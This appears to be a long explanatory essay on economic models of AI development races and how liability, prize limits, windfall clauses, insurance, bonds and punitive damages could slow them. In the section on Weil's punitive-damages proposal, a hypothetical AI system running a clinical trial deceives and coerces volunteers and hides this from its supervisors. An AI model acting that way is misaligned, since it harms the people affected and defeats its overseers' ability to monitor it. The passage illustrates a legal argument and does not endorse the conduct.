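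In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let Safe players give up some of their own speed to slow down an Unsafe rival or speed up a Safe one. For example, a company might report a rival's misconduct, or share staff and knowledge with a careful competitor. The setback still applies, but these measures respond to conduct, whether or not an accident follows.

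Punishment works across a wide range of speed losses to the punisher, and can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If it is strong enough to stop both, punishers do better than Unsafe players at any risk above 33 percent, which covers the whole range where players would be better off Safe. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. In one example, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3 lets rewarders prevail at risks above 44 percent rather than 78 percent. Rewarders remain rare, though, because Safe players who accept rewards without giving any do even better.

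When the risk is low, effective punishment can suppress Unsafe play that would have benefited the developers. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Because rewards don't have this drawback, the researchers suggest using them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and using penalties when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

How often players choose Unsafe also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed players in networks where a few have many connections and most have only a few. In short races, Unsafe play was much less common than in a population where everyone competes with everyone. Making a small number of the best-connected players permanently Safe reduced it further, because others copied them. However, the advantage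 of uneven networks almost vanished when the researchers divided each player's earnings by their number of connections. The result depends on well-connected players earning more because they take part in more races.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a penalty that works even if regulators don't know the risk. Before a race, players can promise each other to play Safe, and only those who break the promise face punishment. Players who refuse to promise may choose Unsafe freely, but players willing to commit then choose Unsafe against them too, so refusing brings no head start. In the simulations, most players refuse to promise and choose Unsafe when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, players who make the promise, keep it and punish those who break it become the most common. If punishing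 lowers the punisher's own payoff too much for the effect it has, some players make the promise and break it.

The commitments avoid over-regulation only in the sense that developers don't give up profitable risks. In all these models, social welfare means the developers' own average payoff. A developer that openly refuses to commit could still injure people outside the race, and nothing in the model would make it compensate them.

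## Does shrinking the prize slow a race more than raising the penalty?

Liability makes an accident more expensive but doesn't change the reward for coming first. A government could reduce that reward instead, for example by capping the winner's price or making the winner share its profits. Kim recommends a price cap for vaccines. For AI, Gan's model allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. In that model, which approach slows the race more depends on how dangerous the technology is.

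### Three labs and a shared hazard

Gan follows three AI labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into building more capable models. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A lab that puts half of its computing power into building more capable models finishes the takeoff period in 18 months.

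More capable models are more dangerous, and so is moving quickly from one to the next. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later stage less dangerous. A slower lab knows more about safety at each stage, but it also spends longer exposed to the models it already has. Gan measures the net benefit of delay as the value of a month, $V$, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent and $V$ is 8.3 percent a month. If all three labs took one month longer, that chance would fall to about 73 percent.

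A catastrophe can start at any lab and destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, each lab has a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize worth $3B$. Lab $n$ wins the prize with probability

$$p_n=\frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}},$$

where $T_n$ is the number of months it takes and $\kappa$ measures how much an early finish matters. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

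Suppose the three labs are level and one considers finishing a month earlier. Getting its money sooner is worth 0.25 percent of its expected earnings. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth another 2.5 percent. The added hazard costs it only $V/3$, because the other two labs haven't sped up. Finishing earlier is therefore profitable as long as $V/3$ is below 2.75 percent, or $V$ is below 8.25 percent.

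In general, the labs stop speeding up where

$$V=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $\pi$, here one half, is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain together. Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Discounting contributes 0.25 percent a month, the contest for the prize contributes 7.5, and the hazard externality contributes 0.50 because each lab ignores the danger to its rivals. If the labs agreed on one pace that was best for them jointly, the hurdle would be only 0.25, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go.

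### Removing the contest or the externality

Gan calculates what the labs would do if one of these forces disappeared:

| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
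| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The research shares are tiny, but they are eventually enough for a lab to finish the race because computing power doubles every six months in the model. The calculation leaves out foreign rivals. If a common rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 47 percent.

The second row is the closest thing in the model to full liability. A lab that had to compensate its rivals for everything they lost would count all the hazard its own research adds. This is an interpretation of the model, since Gan doesn't describe this case as liability. It also assumes the lab could pay after a catastrophe had wiped out its own business. None of the four rows includes harm to anyone outside the labs.

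On this reading, full liability lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 42 percentage points, and taking speed out of the contest lowers it by 63. If the labs already count all of their own hazard, taking speed out of the contest lowers the risk by only 27 points, from 33 to 6 percent, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the harm behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, which is how the 2.5 percent gain from the prize became 7.5 percent in the hurdle. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule.

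The comparison is also between a very strong limit on the prize and a fairly weak penalty. In the third row, the prize goes to a random lab, which no realistic policy would achieve. If the labs instead split half of the prize equally and raced for the other half, $\pi$ would halve and the chance of a catastrophe would be 49 percent. They would have to split about 73 percent of the prize to lower that chance to 33 percent, as in the liability case.

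The penalty covers only what the labs lose. If a lab counted eleven times the hazard its research adds, it would stop where $V$ is 2.75/11, or 0.25 percent, which is the pace of the common rule. So if a catastrophe did ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the labs, and the lab responsible expected to pay for all of it, liability would slow the race more than removing the contest would. An AI catastrophe could easily do that much harm to outsiders, but no lab could pay for the damage.

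Measures that change neither the prize nor the penalty reduce the risk less in the model. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 54 percent. Safety audits such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026 leave the gain from hurrying essentially unchanged. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is 57 percent.

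Publishing every research finding immediately would remove both forces. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward together, so the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan concedes that real open-source releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign competitors.

### How much depends on the assumed danger?

Gan also refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At this level of danger, full liability slows the race slightly more than taking speed out of the contest, reversing the earlier order. The racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, of which the contest contributes only about 1.0. The risk would fall to about 10 percent if speed no longer affected who won, and to about 8 percent under full liability, where each lab counts all of its own hazard. The common rule gives 4 percent, and the contest's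 average share of the gap drops from 65 to 44 percent.

This happens because Gan measures the contest by assuming that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and choosing $\kappa$ to match. The more dangerous the technology, the stronger the pull of the prize must be to explain why labs would move that fast. The 7.5 percent is what remains after subtracting discounting and the hazard externality, so the effect of any other reason to hurry is also attributed to the prize.

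One such reason might be that lab leaders think the danger is smaller. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at full speed below about 12 percent, they would devote more than half of their computing power to research even if speed won them nothing, so shrinking the prize would do little to slow them. In surveys cited by Gan, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

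The 75 percent and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal that gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and describes both as highly uncertain. The model also stops fitting if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of $\kappa$ then leads the labs to choose the 50 percent research share.

The risk also rises with the number of labs. In the main calibration, it is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Polborn found two to be the most dangerous number, partly because Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each lab takes less of it into account as more join. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, the incentive to hurry peaks at three labs, but the total risk keeps rising up to at least five.

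### Sharing the prize with the loser

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that liability alone may not be enough when the winner takes everything. A state that expects total dominance might consider a large forfeited deposit a reasonable price for it. He therefore proposes giving the state that waits a share $S$ of the AGI's value. In his notation, $\pi$ is the probability that the AGI works safely, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ each state's loss from a disaster. Deploying first becomes better than waiting at the same value the planner would choose when the share is

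$$S^*=\frac{(1-\pi)D}{I+2(1-\pi)D}.$$

With $I=10$, $D=100$ and $\pi=0.8$, the numbers used earlier, $S^*$ is 0.4. Other shares give these thresholds:

| Share for the state that waits | First is better than second above | First breaks even above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |
| 50% | never | 75 |

At 40 percent, the two thresholds meet at the planner's value of 62.5, so no state deploys at an expected loss. Tan's penalty of twice the loss produces the same deployment threshold but still leaves a range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

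A payment to the rival delays deployment more than the same payment to somebody the rival doesn't care about, because it raises the reward for waiting as well as lowering the reward for leading. To get the same delay by paying somebody the rival doesn't care about, the winner would have to give away 80 percent of the prize, and it would then deploy at an expected loss anywhere between 62.5 and 187.5.

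The right share is hard to set because it depends on $D$, which nobody knows. It rises from 14 percent when $D$ is 10 to 49 percent when $D$ is 1,000. Raising the share from 40 to 45 percent doubles the value at which going first is better, from 62.5 to 125. Between those two values, the planner would want the AGI, but each state would prefer that the other deploy it. Tan considers it safer to set the share too high than too low, because the gains lost to delay are recoverable and a global catastrophe is not. That holds for lost profits, but not for people who die waiting for a treatment that AGI would have found.

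### Capping the price of a vaccine

In Kim's model, a smaller prize reduces spending on both research and safety. A price cap can therefore correct both kinds of overspending, which none of the liability rules can do.

In the earlier example, where the vaccine was worth \$440 million, a regulator could bring both research and safety to their best levels by cutting the prize to \$79 million. But each firm would then expect to lose about \$7 million and would do better to spend nothing. Firms in Kim's model can't choose to leave the race, so this problem doesn't arise there.

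In this example, shrinking the prize works far better than raising the penalty. A prize of \$107 million would let both firms break even. Each would spend about \$17 million on research instead of \$100 million, and the combined value would be \$323 million, close to the \$329 million maximum for two firms. The unregulated race produces \$166 million, and doubling the damages raises that to only \$169 million.

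The same \$107 million cap would stop both firms from doing any research in the version where the vaccine is harder to find and the firms often fail. The best prize in that version is \$316 million. To set the right cap, a regulator would have to know in advance how hard the vaccine would be to find. The case for a lower prize is also weaker if the public gains more from a vaccine than its full price, as it probably does in a pandemic.

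### Promising to give the winnings away

Firms could also limit the prize themselves. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add such a promise to the *Racing to the Precipice* model, in which the leading firm can be only as careful as its lead allows. They assume the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, and that the firms place some value on the donations.

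In one example, two firms each regard a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster, and one leads by 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each firm values a dollar given to the agreed causes at 60 cents. If both pledge 71 percent of the prize to those causes, losing is less bad, so the follower stops trying to overtake and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 despite the donation, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

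Firms might also sign the clause before they know who will lead. In one of the paper's examples, two such firms face a 23 percent chance of disaster. Both gain by pledging the entire prize if they consider giving it away at most about 42 percent as bad as a disaster. Firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the chance of disaster is 45 percent, and that limit rises to 67 percent.

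These results depend on the firms valuing the causes that receive the donations. If they didn't, every payoff would shrink in the same proportion and the firms' safety wouldn't change. A firm with a big enough lead to be completely safe anyway would also have no reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms that learn their positions during the race would usually still prefer keeping it to having no clause. Its credibility is harder to maintain after the race, when the winner already has a safe AI and only has the payment left to make. They acknowledge that a winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

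### Would the winner pay?

The AI researcher Jan Leike, who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, raised this problem in his 2020 critique *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. A company that made \$11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to \$10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. If the clause's drafters had \$10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike estimates that McDonald's outspent two campaigners it sued for libel by less than a thousand to one, and the campaigners lost. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns because the outcome eventually depends on the judge and the evidence. That is probably right, but a company with trillions of dollars could also lobby to change the law.

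Under English contract law, a developer might be able to avoid much of what it owes under a promise to share its windfall. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, considers a developer that has promised 10 percent of its profits above some level. Shortly before its breakthrough, the developer can keep the promise and pay for certain, or break it and pay only if it loses in court. A judge might consider the coming windfall too speculative and award very little. The developer could also sell its technology to a buyer who knew nothing of the promise, and a court wouldn't make the developer break that sale. Promising shares instead of cash might help, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

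A limit on profits can also drive away a firm's investors before it has won anything. OpenAI used to cap its profits. The company said in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that ordinary shares would let it raise capital on conventional terms. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the planned restructuring would remove the cap, and Fortune (2025) reported in October that it was complete, with Microsoft holding a 27 percent stake worth about \$135 billion. Less money would have slowed OpenAI down, as a smaller prize is meant to do, but investors could have put that money into a rival without a cap.

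A clause signed by every firm avoids this problem until a new competitor enters without signing. A tax or a price cap would also bind newcomers and wouldn't depend on anyone's promise, but a government can impose one only on firms within its jurisdiction.

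## What if the liable party cannot pay or cannot be sued?

Like a price cap, liability binds only firms within a government's reach. Even then, a court can collect only what the liable firm owns. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer who owns \$30,000 and could cause \$100,000 of harm. The injurer could pay only \$30,000 of the damages, leaving the victim to bear the other \$70,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than someone who could cause only \$30,000 of harm.

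Suppose the company that made test flights over a town could cause a crash that does harm worth 1,000, and precautions costing 10 would cut the chance of a crash from 5 to 2 percent. If the company can pay in full, the precautions save it 30 in expected damages, so it takes them. If it owns only 300, they save it just 9, so under strict liability it skips them. It would need assets of at least about 333 for the precautions to be worth the money. Under negligence, a company that takes the precautions isn't liable for a crash. The smaller company then saves 15 by taking them, and it would have reason to take them even if it owned only 200.

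Shavell proves that negligence has this advantage generally if care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse if care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm close to bankruptcy pays for its precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have collected, so care is cheaper for it. In the flight example, this lowers the threshold only from 333 to 327.

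### A winner with nothing but the prize

In the two-firm game, the prize is worth 100, and a firm that is Fast against a Careful rival wins 90 percent of the time. If the winner can pay for all the harm, a large enough harm deters both firms from being Fast. But if the winner owns nothing except the prize, it loses 100 in an accident whether the harm is 100 or 10 million.

A Fast winner has an accident with probability $r$. Against a Careful rival, a firm expects $90(1-r)$ from being Fast and 50 from being Careful, so Fast is worse only if $r$ exceeds 0.44. Against a Fast rival, it expects $50(1-r)$ from being Fast and 10 from being Careful, so Fast is worse only if $r$ exceeds 0.8. With $r$ at 0.2, as in the earlier examples, both firms choose to be Fast at any level of harm.

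For any advantage $w$ from speed, the two thresholds are

$$r>1-\frac{1}{2w}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r>2w-1.$$

The thresholds do not depend on the size of the prize, because a larger prize gives the winner more to pay with but raises the gain from winning in the same proportion. If speed guarantees victory, the second threshold reaches 1, and a firm facing a Fast rival will accept any risk short of certain disaster.

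Assets besides the prize restore the deterrent. With $r$ at 0.2, the winner needs at least 122 in such assets before liability can make mutual care an equilibrium, and at least 300 before it can rule out mutual haste. These assets must also survive the accident. A company whose only product is a vaccine loses most of its value when regulators withdraw the vaccine, around the time victims begin to sue. If an accident destroys the prize, making the winner hand it over adds no deterrent, because the winner would lose it anyway.

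A winner can still probably pay more than a loser, which has spent its money on research and has nothing to sell. This matters if losers can cause accidents too. Suppose each Fast firm has an accident with probability 0.2 whether or not it wins, and must pay for the harm it causes. If both firms could pay in full, both choosing Fast would stop being an equilibrium once the harm from an accident reached 200. If the loser could pay nothing, the harm would have to reach 400. If losers pay nothing, a firm with a 10 percent chance of winning would expect to pay for only a tenth of the accidents it causes.

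Being poor can also lead a competitor to take risks. Beviá and Corchón (2015), in *Dynamic Contests With Bankruptcy*, study a two-period contest in which a competitor that goes bankrupt in the first period cannot compete in the second. A relatively poor competitor may borrow and risk bankruptcy if it cares little about the future, which they call the despair effect.

If the loser of the race causes an accident and is insolvent, the victims bear the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. The winner is the obvious candidate, and in the California DES cases the courts made drug companies pay in proportion to their market share. Making the winner pay compensates the victims, but it gives the loser no reason to be careful.

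### Do cautious firms race less?

Managers who dislike risk may not slow down if the law takes only part of what they owe. In *Risk Aversion in Contests* (1995), Skaperdas and Gan found that the more risk-averse of two contestants always has the better chance of winning under limited liability. Without limited liability, either contestant could have the better chance.

Limited liability has a special meaning here: a contestant pays for its effort only if it wins. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a new professional golfer whose expenses are covered by an investor in return for a share of any winnings. A startup that spends its investors' money is in a similar position.

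Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's formula, and only the winner pays for its effort. If neither minds risk, each spends 33. If one of them instead values money by its square root, so that winning 100 is only twice as good as winning 25, it spends 47, its rival spends 36, and it wins 56 percent of the time. Spending more works like insurance for the risk-averse contestant, because it gives up part of its winnings for a better chance of having any and pays nothing if it loses.

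Liu and colleagues extend this to any number of identical contestants and show that greater risk aversion raises everyone's spending. When contestants have to pay up front, whether they win or lose, greater risk aversion usually lowers spending. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, report that in that case the less risk-averse of two otherwise identical contestants spends more, at least if their attitudes to a given gamble don't change with wealth.

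In the two-firm game, a winner with no other assets ends up with either 100 or nothing. A firm without other assets therefore makes the choice that gives it the best chance of keeping the 100, whether or not it is risk-averse. Risk aversion starts to matter when the firm has other assets to lose. If those assets are worth exactly 122 and the harm is at least 222, a risk-neutral firm facing a Careful rival is indifferent between Careful and Fast, and a risk-averse firm prefers Careful.

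### Insurance, bonds and parent companies

The injurer in Shavell's example, who has \$30,000, may well decide not to buy \$100,000 of liability insurance, because 70 percent of the premium would cover damages he would not otherwise have to pay. A government can require him to buy it, as most American states require car owners to do.

If insurers can see how careful a firm is, compulsory insurance solves much of the problem. In the two-firm game with $r$ at 0.2 and a harm of 400, a fair premium is 80 for a Fast winner and nothing for a Careful one. A Fast winner can't pay damages of 400 out of a prize of 100, but it can pay the premium, so the incentives are the same as if it could pay the damages in full. If the harm is above 500, the premium exceeds the prize and a Fast winner can't afford to release its product. A firm also has to pay the premium before it has sold anything, but Shavell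 (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that premiums won't keep out a worthwhile business if it can borrow against its future gains.

If insurers can't see how careful a firm is, they have to charge Fast and Careful winners the same premium. A fully insured firm then pays nothing extra for being Fast, and both firms race however large the harm. Shavell describes an electric utility worth \$200 million that must buy a \$1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. With the policy, it may skip extra inspections or staff training that its insurer wouldn't notice. Without insurance, it would at least have its \$200 million at stake. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of this concern.

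Insurance can make a firm less careful even when it covers too little to prevent bankruptcy after an accident. In an example in Shavell's later article, an accident does harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 cuts its probability from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 takes care, because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. After paying even a small premium, the same person has less than 50 to lose, and care is no longer worth its cost.

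An insurer, like a court, can more easily check whether a lab in a race ran a safety test than judge whether it took enough time. Insurers also set premiums largely from past claims, and a new technology has none. They may not have enough capital to cover the largest harms, which is why nuclear insurers share the risk in pools.

A posted bond doesn't depend on what insurers can observe about the firm. The firm sets money aside before it releases its product and forfeits it to the victims if there is an accident. The firm still has a reason to be careful because it would lose its own money. Because the money is set aside, the owners can't pay it out to themselves before claims arrive. In the two-firm game, a bond of 300 would make up for the missing assets.

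But a bond also keeps out firms that ought to compete. Shavell's earlier article describes a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage, but whose accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is only \$100,000. An owner willing and able to pay \$100,000 should be allowed to run it, but a rule requiring \$2 million in assets would exclude that owner. The later article studies minimum asset requirements, which are similar to bonds, and finds that, for this reason, the best requirement is always below the full harm. Compulsory insurance does better than any such requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, but otherwise either may be better.

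Excluding poorer firms also reduces the number of competitors in a race. It is unclear whether this helps, because fewer competitors make a race safer in some of the models discussed earlier but not in others.

The third remedy is to make a richer party liable along with the firm, such as its parent company, main investor or lender. Joint liability puts more assets at stake. It also improves care if the richer party can see what the firm is doing, because that party will insist on precautions. A parent company with seats on the board can probably see enough to do this, but a bank probably can't. In the two-firm game, a lender that couldn't tell Fast from Careful would have to charge every winner the same amount for its exposure. That would reduce the net prize, but the size of the prize doesn't affect the thresholds, so both firms would race as before.

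Investors can also respond by leaving less money for a court to take. Shavell cites work by Boyd and Ingberman on parties who reduce their own capital for this reason, even though it hurts their business somewhat. A large company might fund a risky lab through a partner with little capital. For these reasons, several of the models he discusses favor making the richer party pay for only part of the harm.

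### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Some harms would cost more than any firm, its parent company and its insurer could pay together. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should charge AI companies for the risk of such harms before they occur. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes adding punitive damages to ordinary ones when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened.

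In his example, a company deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers \$100,000 of harm, for a total of \$10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing \$1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is \$2 billion, so each participant receives \$20 million in punitive damages. A large company can pay \$2 billion now, but no one could have collected \$1 trillion from it after the catastrophe.

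The example leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. If deployment had only a one-in-ten chance of ending in such a lawsuit, the company would expect to pay \$200 million for a risk worth \$2 billion. The court would have to award \$20 billion to offset this, and the company might then be judgment-proof again.

The two-firm game shows roughly how common the smaller accidents must be. A winner that owns only the prize would stay Careful against a Careful rival only if more than 44 percent of Fast launches ended in a ruinous judgment. If the winner had assets of 1,000, including the prize, and the judgment took all of them, 4.4 percent would be enough against a Careful rival and 8 percent against a Fast one. The proposal therefore suits large companies better than startups.

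American law would need to change first. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. The multiple in the clinical trial is 200. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that there is no precedent for basing the sum on harm that never occurred. He thinks courts have the power to make these changes but that legislatures are more likely to make them.

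Weil was replying to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. According to Weil, they doubt that liability can deal with very large harms, worry that strict liability would hinder innovation, and expect the law to develop too slowly. They also point out that developers who misjudge the danger may proceed regardless of what they might owe.

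He answers the last two points with legislation. A statute could set the rules before the first accident and require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimates the danger would then have to persuade an insurer that does not underestimate it. On innovation, he argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize research that benefits the public. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave in February, describes his framework as a combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

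Nobody knows how a jury would arrive at 0.2 percent. If it settled on 0.02 percent instead, the punitive damages would fall from \$2 billion to \$200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it earlier, without a jury's knowledge of how the system failed. That is a fair answer, but a regulator can require a precaution without putting an exact price on the disaster it prevents.

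Readers of Weil's summary raised the more basic objection that a company might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. He also concedes that the proposal works poorly if companies expect few small accidents before a large one.

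Weil sees no way to make a company pay for hurrying its rivals. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that caused harm, no court would hold Meta liable. In the opening example, both labs skipped the safety test because neither had to pay for hurrying the other.

### When no court is left

After some disasters there would be nobody to sue, nobody to pay or no working court. Making several companies jointly liable does little to help. Weil estimates that it would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

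Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that liability can still deter a developer beforehand. Survivable and unsurvivable failures come from the same fault, and a developer about to deploy can't tell which it would get. Fear of paying for a survivable failure therefore makes an unsurvivable one less likely too.

Liability deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay. In Tan's example, the AGI fails 20 percent of the time, and a penalty of 200 raises the minimum value at which a state deploys it from 12.5 to 62.5. If no court survived to collect the penalty after three in four failures, the minimum would rise only to 25, and restoring the full effect would take a penalty of 800. The less survivable the failures are, the more a government has to rely on measures that take effect before deployment, such as safety rules, compulsory insurance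 or a deposit that a developer forfeits for skipping certification.

### Rivals in another country

A country that makes its own developers liable may worry about losing the race to a country that doesn't. In the two-firm game, suppose a home firm can and must pay for its accidents, while a foreign firm pays nothing and ignores the harm it causes. The foreign firm is always Fast. If $r$ is 0.2 and the harm is below 400, the home firm is Fast too, so its liability changes neither the odds of winning nor the risk. Above 400, the home firm becomes Careful and its chance of winning drops from 50 to 10 percent, but the risk of an accident falls only from 20 to 18 percent.

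Liability in one country works much better if the rival would suffer from a disaster too. Suppose an accident does 1,000 of harm, split equally between two countries, and each developer cares about its own country's half. Without liability, this is the stag hunt described earlier, in which both could be Careful or both Fast. Now suppose the home country makes its developer compensate the other country for any accident it causes, and the developer can pay. The home developer then does better by being Careful whatever its rival does. Knowing this, the foreign developer expects 50 from being Careful and 0 from being Fast, so both are Careful although only one is liable. Both being Fast stops being an equilibrium at a harm of 667, compared with 4,000 without liability.

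Enmity can undo this by making the foreign state value winning more. If it valued winning at 300 instead of 100, it would expect 180 from being Fast against a Careful rival and 150 from being Careful, so it would race, and the liable country would probably lose.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines in more detail how enmity affects races between states. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology that could harm both. In each period, a state can wait to learn more or deploy at once. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves its chance of coming first but raises the risk of a disaster.

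A state that has fallen behind waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or too far behind to have much chance. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it cuts corners on safety. A safety rule that shrinks the leader's lead could therefore raise or lower the shared risk. Once the laggard catches up, the risk is higher if the states are moderately hostile, but it can be lower if they are bitter enemies, because the laggard no longer has to gamble. By this reasoning, slowing down is most dangerous for a country whose rival is hostile and close enough to gain by cutting corners.

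Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase total risk, because states then deploy more dangerous versions. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk, and more hostile states reach that level sooner. If, to keep its lead, a government subsidized safety research instead of imposing liability, it could therefore increase the risk.

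A court's power over foreign developers depends on the technology. A foreign drug maker that sells in the United States usually has customers, payments or property there, so an American court can often collect from it. Liability then applies to everyone who sells in the American market, wherever they developed the drug. This does not help with an accident in a foreign laboratory or a weapon that its maker never sells. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's damages awards, but he doubts it is feasible. He also expects liability to fail if governments nationalize AI development, since the developer would then be a state. States rarely let foreign courts rule on their conduct, although in the Space Liability Convention of 1972 they accepted liability to one another for damage from falling space objects.

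## How do nuclear power, oil shipping and spaceflight divide catastrophic losses?

A single accident involving a reactor, tanker or rocket can do more harm than its owner could pay for. Governments have therefore divided the losses into layers, in which one party pays up to a limit, another pays the next part, and the state or the victims bear the rest. The limits also affect who has a reason to prevent the accident.

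### One reactor's share of an accident

In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which sets out who pays when an accident at a commercial nuclear plant harms the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Private insurance pays first. The owner of each plant site must have a \$500 million policy, which costs about \$1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If the harm exceeds \$500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal shares of the excess into an industry pool, up to about \$158 million per reactor. They contribute to this pool only after an accident.

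If the pool looks too small, each owner can be charged another 5 percent, which raises the maximum to \$165.9 million per reactor. The insurance policy and the pool then total about \$16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If losses exceed that limit, Congress is committed only to deciding whether more relief is needed.

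For harm of $D$ million dollars, each reactor's share is

$$\frac{D-500}{95}$$

until it reaches the maximum. An accident that did \$10 billion of harm would leave \$9.5 billion for the pool, or \$100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same as the owner of any other. A company with 20 reactors would owe \$2 billion. No owner has to pay more than \$24.7 million per reactor in one year, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the payments would take five years.

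| Harm to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid per reactor | One reactor's part of the harm | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$400 million | \$400 million | nothing | 0% | nothing |
| \$10 billion | \$500 million | \$100 million | 1% | nothing |
| \$50 billion | \$500 million | \$165.9 million | 0.3% | \$33.7 billion |

No American nuclear accident has exceeded the private insurance coverage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurers about \$71 million in claims and legal expenses.

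Sharing the loss among 95 parties gives each of them little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution at one reactor lowers the yearly chance of the \$10 billion accident by one in ten thousand. It prevents \$1 million of expected harm a year, but saves that reactor's owner only \$10,000 in expected payments to the pool. The insurer saves \$50,000, some of which it might pass on in a lower premium. The owners of the other 94 reactors save the remaining \$940,000.

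The risk of losing the reactor itself gives owners a much stronger reason to be careful than their liability to the public does. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about \$1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since required owners to insure against damage on the site, and the minimum coverage is now \$1.06 billion.

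### Who escapes the bill?

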